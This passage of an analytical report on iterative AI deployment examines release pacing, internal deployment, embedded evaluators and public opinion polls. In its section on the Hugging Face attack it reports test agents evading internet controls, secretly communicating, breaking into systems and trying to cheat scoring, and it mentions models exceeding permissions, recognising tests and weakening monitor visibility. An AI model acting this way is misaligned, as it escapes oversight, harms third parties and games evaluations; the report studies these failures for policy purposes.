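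If the NCSC is right, Glasswing prepared for a somewhat different danger. Its partners were looking for undiscovered flaws, while these attackers relied on known flaws that organisations hadn't fixed. Ordinary updates and better passwords could have closed many of those gaps years before Mythos. The attackers' success doesn't prove that Anthropic released Fable 5 too early, because nobody has shown that they used a model of Mythos's class. There has been no catastrophe, but that isn't proof that nine weeks was enough. To measure what Glasswing achieved, researchers would need to compare attacks on its partners with attacks on similar organisations that were left out.

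Pensions and benefits continued to arrive, and Burnham said that staff had followed "a well-rehearsed plan". In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, the department's defence failed but its remedy worked, at least for the payments. Online services were still down on 1 December.

### How fast everyone else moves

Patching software is one of the quickest kinds of adaptation. Other kinds are much slower, as are most of the institutions responsible for them. One common measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates are closer to four months.

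| What has to happen | How long it took | How loose the comparison is |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases its next important model | 63 days from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, and 63 from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Cyber | Loose: the gap says nothing about how much the models improved |
| AI can do tasks twice as long | About four to seven months | Loose: the tasks are mostly software work |
| Maintainers patch a serious flaw | Two weeks on average, or up to 90 days under the usual deadline | Fairly close for hacking, though users still have to install the patch |
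| Attackers exploit a published flaw | 80 days at the median in early 2026 | Close for hacking, but most flaws are never exploited |
| A state law takes effect after the governor signs it | Nine months for New York's RAISE Act | Loose: leaves out the time spent writing it |
| A large new law goes from proposal to entry into force | 39 months for the EU's AI Act | Very loose: most of its duties began later still |
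| A worker trains for a new profession | Three years for a typical British nursing degree | Very loose: many people need only a short course |

If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months, it grows about 48-fold in the 39 months it took to pass the AI Act. If it doubles every four months, it grows about 860-fold. Neither figure is a forecast, but a modest change in the doubling time makes a very large difference by the time a law passes, so lawmakers can't know at the start what kind of AI their law will apply to.

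Rules that officials can apply to each new model would spare lawmakers some of this trouble, but workers have no similar shortcut. Someone who begins a nursing degree because AI has taken over her office job needs that choice to make sense for three years. At the 2026 pace, developers would release about 17 important models before she graduated. She needs money to live on while she studies and a good forecast of which jobs will last, and a few more weeks between releases would hardly help her.

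### Slowing down on purpose

Some people in the AI industry want it to give everyone more time to respond. Employees argued for this in a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the subject again in a September essay.

How much time defenders gain depends on whether a developer delays wider release or training. Suppose the leading developer would have a dangerous model in April, and rivals would make the same capability widely available in December. If the leader builds its model on schedule but gives it only to defenders, they get eight months to prepare. If the leader postpones training by three months and the rivals carry on, defenders first see the capability in July and get only five months. A pause by one company can therefore shorten the time defenders have to prepare. This would not happen if the rivals were copying the leader,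 because its pause would slow them too. If every company waits three months, defenders still get eight months, and everyone has three more months to deal with the models that already exist.

Glasswing was a delay of the first kind. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August was closer to the second, although the company paused because it was worried about its own models, not to give outsiders more time. Since Amodei's essay, Anthropic has again kept its strongest hacking functions from the general public while giving them to more defenders. On 6 October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who can show they qualify.

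The American restrictions in June show how a delay can fail to achieve its purpose. They cut off both defenders and possible attackers from Mythos 5. Defenders could still use Anthropic's older models, but for 18 days nobody outside the company could use its newest ones to find and fix vulnerabilities.

The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals will not wait, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. Anthropic expected many companies to catch up by June 2027 whatever it did, which supports the objection. In 2026 it responded by helping defenders before those companies caught up, which makes sense even if nobody else slows down. A longer delay needs some agreement among companies, and probably among governments. Landemore and Tang would have a citizens' assembly decide how fast development should go.

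Burnham proposed a more conventional route, a "Manchester Compact" agreed by the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he hopes it will cover, including prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. Amodei endorsed the idea the same day and said that "no company or country can do this alone", according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). But US President Donald Trump has warned against slowing AI down, and an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers. The timing is also poor, because the leaders meet in November 2027, five months after the end of the period in which Anthropic expected its rivals to catch up. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit.

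### Somebody has to do the work

A second objection to giving society more time is that people may waste it. Nobody is in charge of adapting a whole society, and the months before a danger arrives look much like any others. A hospital that learns in April that hackers will have better tools by December still has patients to treat, and it may not have anyone who can rewrite its software.

The United States went into 2026 with fewer people to do this work. Its main civilian cybersecurity agency had lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, and in the spring the administration proposed cutting the agency's programmes by another $700 million. Mother Jones pointed out that new money would not bring back the lost experience. Bank of America could hire 1,000 contractors within months, but a small water company and most of the volunteers who maintain open-source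 code could not.

Glasswing had a similar imbalance. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits for using its model as it gave in cash to open-source security groups. Partners could use some of those credits to write patches, but there were too few people to check reports and test fixes. Anthropic recognised this within two months and said it would shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them. If it had planned for that in April, more of the nine weeks might have gone into patches.

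One remedy would be to measure preparation by work done as well as by days. Before widening access to a model that is good at hacking, a developer could publish how many of the serious flaws it had reported were patched, and what share would have to be patched before release. It would have to choose that share carefully, because a single neglected project could otherwise delay a useful model for years. It would also need a plan for flaws that nobody is going to fix. Anthropic had no such test for Fable 5. It made the general release depend on its own safeguards, so slow patching by maintainers was not a reason to wait.

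The public has received less help with its own preparations. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who advised people after a week of alarming headlines to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". This is sensible advice for someone whose bank might be offline for a day, and anyone can follow it in an afternoon, but it would not help a pensioner if the ministry had not sent their pension.

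## Dangers that public exposure does not reveal

Iterative deployment depends on people using a system, seeing what goes wrong and responding. This doesn't work for some dangers. A harm may be too large or permanent for anyone to recover and learn from it, or it may begin only when models pass a certain level of capability. It may also come from a system the public never sees, or from behaviour that ordinary use doesn't bring out.

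The argument's first premise, that people can undo the effects of a release, fails when the harm is permanent. The second, that serious faults show up in public use, fails when a system or its behaviour is hidden. The fifth, that lessons from one system apply to the next, fails when the next system crosses a capability threshold.

### Harm that nobody can undo

OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o. If a future model helped someone create and release a new pathogen, its developer could switch the model off just as quickly, but the pathogen would keep spreading. The developer would learn that its safeguards had failed too late to prevent the outbreak. OpenAI accepted in 2025 that the possible harms extend to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It planned to use secure test environments to look for dangerous behaviours that it could not observe in the real world.

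A record of safe releases is limited evidence that the next release will be safe. Suppose a developer has released ten models without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same unknown chance of causing one. By the calculation used for faults in test conversations, this record can't rule out a chance as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Almost everyone thinks the risk was lower than that, but they base this on tests and knowledge of the models, not on the record. The developer would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe to rule out a chance above 1% at the same confidence. By then its models would be far more capable than the first ones, so the early releases would provide little evidence about the risk of the latest.

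### Harm that begins at a threshold

Breaking into a well-protected computer network might take 20 steps, all of which have to work. A model's chance of completing the break-in then depends heavily on how reliably it performs each step.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom, reliability at each step rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of a complete break-in rises about 70-fold. People who tried the 80% model could honestly report that it was hopeless at hacking. Having seen only failed attempts, they would not know how close the danger was, though a developer that tested single steps would. Real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which would let them succeed with lower reliability at each step, but their chance of success could still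 rise steeply.

### Does one system teach about the next?

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment assumes that AI improves steadily, so that people can learn from each system what to expect of the next. But in 2025 the company warned against assuming that current training methods will produce well-behaved models "by default".

In his reply, Mowshowitz rejected three assumptions in OpenAI's text, including that there will be no abrupt changes. He listed several OpenAI releases that felt to him like jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. He worries that precautions that worked on one model may stop working on the next, though he doesn't expect AI to go overnight from being of little use to improving itself. He thinks precautions will probably stop working just as failures become more dangerous, because greater capability causes both. For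 example, a model must be able to recognise its monitors to evade them, and one that can do so can probably also do more damage.

He expects another abrupt change when AI no longer needs a person for any part of a job. While one step still needs a human, that person limits how fast the AI can work and may notice if it goes wrong. Once no step needs a human, the AI becomes much more useful and much harder to supervise at the same time.

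Mowshowitz still supports iterative deployment for now, with suitable precautions, but he thinks it works well only when developers also use what they learn to decide when to stop. He also objects that OpenAI considers only what people learn from a release. In his view, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of use and investment, and it would have done so whether progress was smooth or sudden. Developers can therefore learn something useful from a release that also leaves everyone less time to apply it.

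OpenAI and Mowshowitz disagree more about safety than about capability. In the 20-step example, a model's skill improves smoothly while the harm it can do rises steeply, so both could be right, OpenAI about the skill and Mowshowitz about the danger.

Forecasts could help to settle this. Before training its next model, a developer could write down what it expects the model to do, which safeguards will hold and what new faults will appear, using only what it knows from current models. OpenAI's view would gain support if the forecasts kept coming true, especially those about safeguards. Mowshowitz's view would gain support if a safeguard that had worked on several models suddenly failed on the next, or if a serious fault appeared that no earlier model had shown in a milder form. The developer would have to publish the forecasts in advance, because after a failure somebody can nearly always find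 an earlier sign of it.

OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning gave its monitors less useful information than its predecessor's had, which is some evidence that a safeguard is already weakening. Because OpenAI detected the change itself, this looks more like a gradual loss that a careful developer can track than a sudden collapse.

### Systems that the public never sees

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Developers have good reasons to use a model internally before releasing it, and OpenAI has found faults in its models this way. But the people who report the faults, those who judge them and those who want the model finished all work for the same company.

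METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing a model just before release misses dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how a model with aims its developer didn't intend might, for example, run copies of itself inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, also thinks that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use.

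The developers' own figures suggest that internal use has grown very fast. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings, so they need outside confirmation. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

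The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a report that METR, an outside organisation, published on 5 November after investigating Anthropic for 11 weeks. By one broad measure of ability, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, particularly to models the public had never used. Anthropic had finished training three of these models between July and October.

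Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people can easily misjudge their own productivity. Even if it is accurate, the company as a whole may have gained much less. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would get done about twice as fast.

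Internal deployment breaks the feedback loop between the public and developers because the public is always reporting on an older model. If users find a fault two months after a model's release, the developer may already be using its successor to write the training code for the model after that. The users' report can still improve the released model, but nobody outside the company has tried the successor. If AI also shortens the time between models, each report will arrive further behind the work it is supposed to guide.

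Public releases alone can also make continuous progress look like a jump. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could see one leap at Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but the unreleased models show that the rate itself is rising. Progress that is continuous for a developer, as OpenAI says it can be, can therefore seem abrupt to people who never had access to the models in between.

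### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case of harm from an unreleased system began inside OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The activity came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

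In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

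No member of the public could have warned of the attack, because nobody outside OpenAI was using the model. Even if ChatGPT's users had reported every fault they met that summer, OpenAI would have learned nothing about it from them. The attack also came out of the kind of controlled testing that OpenAI had proposed in 2025 for risks too serious to study in public.

In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response to a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. The argument's third premise, that reports reach someone able to act, can evidently fail within one organisation. OpenAI later concluded that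 its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if the company had been running it on these tests.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI led to an investigation. So outsiders noticed the fault before the developer understood it, but they were victims of it rather than users.

The incident offers evidence for both sides of the continuity dispute. AI systems have cheated to earn higher scores for at least a decade, and OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating had become more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the main model. This supports the view that milder faults precede serious ones. But OpenAI traced the increase only afterwards, with monitors it had improved using hindsight, and a gradual change is of little use as a warning if nobody measures it in time.

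### The same model under pressure

One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to customers. In a shorter account of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Sol's users may not have noticed the same tendency because they were using it under very different conditions. In a later test, OpenAI found that running models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them. If a model did this in 10% of runs without those protections, a reduction of that size would bring the rate below 0.1%.

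Ordinary use also rarely puts a model in the situation that brought out the behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Agents with an impossible task and a lot of computing time rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. A customer who asks an agent to book a table at a full restaurant will probably settle for another restaurant long before the agent does anything similar.

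Developers can deliberately create high-stakes situations to test models. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic put them through long conversations in simulated high-stakes settings, VentureBeat reported. Anthropic expected this to catch behaviour that was less likely to appear in ordinary testing with real users. It added that no single team could think of every scenario worth trying.

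Models can sometimes recognise that they are in a test, which Apollo Research lists among the main limits of testing a finished model. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may behave badly in real use, so users are a good source of evidence about everyday faults. But public use would not expose a model that behaves badly only when it controls a power grid, and the first real evidence of that fault may be a blackout.

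### A release that internal tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026, but shelved the release in September. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the company did so because the model sometimes took actions in tests that it was not authorised to take.

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update only after users complained, but its own tests were enough to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This is good evidence that a developer can find a fault without exposing the public to it, at least when it has thought to test for that fault.

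OpenAI's decision not to release the model is weak evidence that outsiders can rely on developers to hold back unsafe models. To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know how often the model exceeded its permissions, what rate OpenAI would have accepted and whether staff would go on using the model. Independent researchers can test a released model and dispute the company's account of it, but they can't test one that the company keeps to itself. They also won't usually hear about a model that barely passed, so a few well-publicised refusals could make a company look stricter than it is.

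Courts and regulators can sometimes obtain information that the public cannot. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the public has no right to see them. In November the state sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit may eventually make internal documents public, though probably long after OpenAI has replaced the models they describe.

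### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer, are a partial answer. Ideally, they have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they could observe models during training, talk to staff, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in his September essay, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

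By December 2026 the two companies had gone about it quite differently. METR is the only evaluator to appear at both.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
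| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models as they train | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

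METR's team at Anthropic has the best terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

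OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Critics quickly compared the terms with Altman's promise of employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. She thought that only two of the four could talk to employees, who can tell investigators what they have missed. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the evaluators could investigate. OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

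Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which the non-profit's staff would study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Its staff could tell the public what they had asked to see and whether OpenAI had refused, but they could not publish results about internal-only models, the kind of system behind the Hugging Face attack. Those results will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nobody outside management seeing them but does not inform the public.

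Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and publish two reports. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can reveal the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomed the four choices but noticed that none of their projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

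In their Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they need good relations with developers and worried that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from calling in outsiders. They acknowledged that this concern had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to review transcripts that were too long for three people to read.

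METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic, produced under an earlier arrangement, shows what outsiders can achieve. People who used only Anthropic's products could not have discovered three unreleased models or measured how much they were speeding up the company's work. But Anthropic removed a lot from the published version. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he thought that revealing what was driving the acceleration would help competitors go faster too. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it applies most strongly to the findings the public has most reason to want.

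Embedded evaluators can therefore find faults in hidden systems and report some of them, which partly restores the second and third premises. They cannot make a developer act before its next step, as the fourth premise requires. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions. A developer could give the findings more influence by agreeing not to train or use a more capable model until it had publicly answered the most serious ones.

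### What public use still contributes

People who favour iterative deployment can accept all this and still defend public release. Most faults in AI systems are ordinary, such as flattery, wrong doses or broken safeguards, and large numbers of users are very likely to run into them. Embedded evaluators looking for sabotage in a training run won't notice that a chatbot gives bad marriage advice. Even Mowshowitz thinks that, for now, releasing models does more good than harm.

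Supporters of public exposure can also argue that experience makes warnings believable. In 2019 many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2, which hardly anyone had used. By 2026 people had seen AI agents exceed their instructions in small ways, such as the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Someone who has read about that case can more easily understand why a company might shelve a model that won't stay within its permissions. Without such examples, the public would have to take a developer's word about dangers in systems it can't see, and developers often have something to gain from making their models sound powerful.

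This reply is persuasive for dangers that have a harmless everyday version. A gym booking prepares people to believe a warning about disobedient agents, but years of helpful answers about biology wouldn't prepare them to believe one about pathogens. Familiarity also wasn't enough to change how the companies behaved. Altman did not promise to admit outside evaluators until after the details of the Hugging Face attack had become public. The damage from that attack was limited partly by luck. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

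## How well public reaction tracks danger

People who rely on the public to notice trouble with AI are treating public reaction as an alarm. The public can miss a danger, or it can raise a false alarm when there is little danger.

Most of the Dutch public at first missed the danger that led to the childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which benefit claims its staff should check, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many had to repay more than they could afford. The model was only one cause, alongside a harsh law and officials who ignored complaints. But each family dealt with the authority alone, and most of the country took no notice until journalists investigated in 2018. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, this system had by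 then been affecting members of the public directly for years. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

A harmless Facebook experiment set off a false alarm in 2017. Researchers had trained two chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The training didn't reward the chatbots for writing proper English, so they drifted into repetitive phrases that people couldn't follow. The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted chatbots that could bargain with humans, but news stories around the world described engineers hurriedly shutting down an AI that had invented its own language.

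Public reaction can be a useful warning even if the public misses some dangerous AI systems and objects to some harmless ones. Suppose that ten of every 100 systems are dangerous, and that the public objects strongly to 60% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. About 18% of the systems it objects to (six of 33) will then be dangerous, compared with about 6% of the rest (four of 67). An outcry would therefore be a good reason to investigate a system but a poor reason, by itself, to ban it. If the public were equally likely to object to dangerous and harmless systems, officials could learn nothing about a system's danger from the public's reaction.

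### What people say and what they do

The best international baseline is a survey about generative AI that researchers in Italy, Denmark, the UK and South Korea conducted with 24,493 people in 11 countries. Social Europe (2026) dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–2025 in another, both before the incidents of 2026. Most people in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate the technology, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK.

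The researchers also asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers. Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, and lowest when new jobs appeared as well. Support also tended to be lower in Denmark and Norway, perhaps because people there get more help if they lose their jobs. These answers look like sensible judgements about who gains and who loses, which is a separate matter from whether a model might break into a hospital's network.

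More recent polls come mostly from the United States. NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026 and found that 26% had a positive view of AI, 46% a negative view and 27% a neutral one. It also found that 57% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, while 34% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The polling firm SSRS reports that 52% of American adults told the Pew Research Center in June that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

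AI use grew over the same period. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. In that survey, 49% used chatbots, compared with a third in 2024, and 44% used ChatGPT, compared with 18% in 2023. Pew changed its questions in 2026, so part of the increase may come from the wording. The rise may also have been uneven. In NBC and CNBC polls, the share of people who said they had recently used an AI platform fell from 53% in August 2025 to 48% in December, then rose to 56% in March 2026.

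Some people both use AI and dislike it. In the NBC poll, 56% of voters had recently used AI and 57% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, so at least 13% must have been in both groups. The real overlap is probably much larger. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, and 48% of them expected it to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. In The Next Web (2026), Jeffrey Gottfried of Pew said of Americans, "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it".

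Someone can dislike AI because of its expected effects on society and still use it heavily because it is useful to them. An office worker may find that a chatbot saves her an hour a day and still expect chatbots to put her colleagues out of work. Among all adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 30% thought chatbots helped their own productivity and 5% thought they hurt it, but 40% expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* describes a similar pattern in earlier polls, in which people worried more about employment in general than about their own jobs.

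An office worker who gave up AI on her own would lose the hour it saves her without protecting anyone's job. A student who thinks chatbots are ruining education may use one because his classmates do. Other people hardly choose to use AI, since search engines put AI summaries above their results, and 60% of adults read them. A developer therefore can't treat a growing number of users as proof that the public approves, and a campaigner can't treat a hostile poll as proof that the product harms its users.

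### Vivid events and gradual changes

People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example. In a 1978 study, the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues found that Americans thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. Tornadoes are easier to recall because they make the news more often than asthma deaths do.

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, are an obvious target for public concern about AI. They are large, noisy and close to people's homes, while a model that deceives its developer is invisible. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 65% of the 1,000 adults in an August 2026 survey opposed building data centres in their communities. When asked for reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15%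 their quality of life and 10% the cost of water and electricity. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Most of these objections may be sound, but they are about the buildings and would apply equally if the computers were streaming films.

A frightening forecast can also get more attention than the evidence so far. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, April 2026) linked part of the backlash to technology executives' predictions of mass unemployment. At the time, most of the 6,000 executives in one study had seen little effect from AI on their operations, and American unemployment had fallen to 4.3% in March. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, called some of the talk irresponsible. But low unemployment in March can't disprove a forecast about the next few years, and people who wait for jobs to disappear will have less time to prepare.

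Public reaction to a gradual change can fade while the harm continues. In 2019 the economist Frances Moore and her colleagues published a study of how often people remarked on the weather in more than two billion Twitter posts. After a few years of unusual temperatures, people stopped mentioning them, but the mood of their posts still got worse in such weather.

Opinion on AI may be following the same course. SSRS reports that 52% of people were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Pew had already recorded 52% in the summer of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became famous, so the increase came before then. The share was the same three years later, although by METR's slower estimate the length of the tasks that AI can do had grown about 35-fold.

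This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people got used to the danger. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and both may have grown. Many people may also have made up their minds in 2023. Either way, a government can't use a measure that barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra to decide which of them needs stricter controls.

### Getting GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Users had complained in April that GPT-4o flattered them too much, but the version they wanted back in August was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in the spring.

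Users had several reasonable complaints. OpenAI gave them no choice and little explanation, and Navarre (2025), in *What Can We Learn From the Messy ChatGPT-5 Rollout?*, describes memory problems that disrupted people's ongoing work. But he also thinks users missed a personality they had "grown to love", which GPT-5 had replaced with a safer, more neutral tone that felt flat. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch.

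People protest about what they have lost. Users notice at once when they lose a flattering companion, but they may find it much harder to see the harm it was doing. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked weakening their judgement. If such conversations are also the ones that make people most attached to a chatbot, protest is a misleading guide to danger, because it is loudest when the developer removes the danger.

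Navarre advises companies to treat continuity as a feature and to let people choose whether to move to a new version. This is good advice for a company that wants to keep its customers, but following it would make a faulty model harder to withdraw, because more people would have arranged their work or lives around it. A very small share of users was enough to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT for six months. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

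### Company money and machine-written comments

AI companies and their investors spend money to influence elections and laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter rules, started in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

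*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories, so their spending seems to have had little effect on voters. But lobbying a few lawmakers can be cheaper and more effective than persuading millions of voters. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill for frontier models after large technology companies opposed it. A legislature may therefore do very little about AI even when the public is very worried about it.

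Companies can also try to make people less worried. Angelo quotes Lehane saying that the industry had to do "a much better job" of explaining why AI would be good for people and their families. In an interview with Axios, he said that AI companies could get "crushed by bad politics" unless they shared the wealth they create, as Alaska does with its oil revenue. Sharing the wealth would address one of the public's real concerns, but neither that nor a better explanation would make a model less likely to attack somebody's computers.

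Machine-written comments are a cheaper way to distort what officials hear. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them in support of the repeal, and a college student who opposed it had used simple software to produce 7.7 million.

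Language models make fake comments harder to spot, because they can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, which OpenAI had not yet released in full, to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments, and withdrew them after the experiment. People he tested did no better than guessing when they tried to tell such comments from human ones.

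Officials can guard against fake comments by reading comments for their arguments and ignoring how many there are. Good pollsters choose whom to ask, so fake respondents can't overwhelm a poll in the same way. Deliberative forums also choose their participants, and can give them time to learn about less visible dangers before they answer.

### What voters meant in November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which many commentators called the first AI election. The commentators' favourite evidence was NBC's exit poll, in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

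Other pollsters got very different numbers because they asked different questions.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| NBC, exit poll | How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |
| Pew, before the election | Is AI very important to your vote? | 44% said yes, compared with 84% for the economy |
| Quinnipiac, before the election | Would stricter limits on AI development make you more likely to support a candidate? | Nearly three-quarters said yes |
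| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1% said AI |

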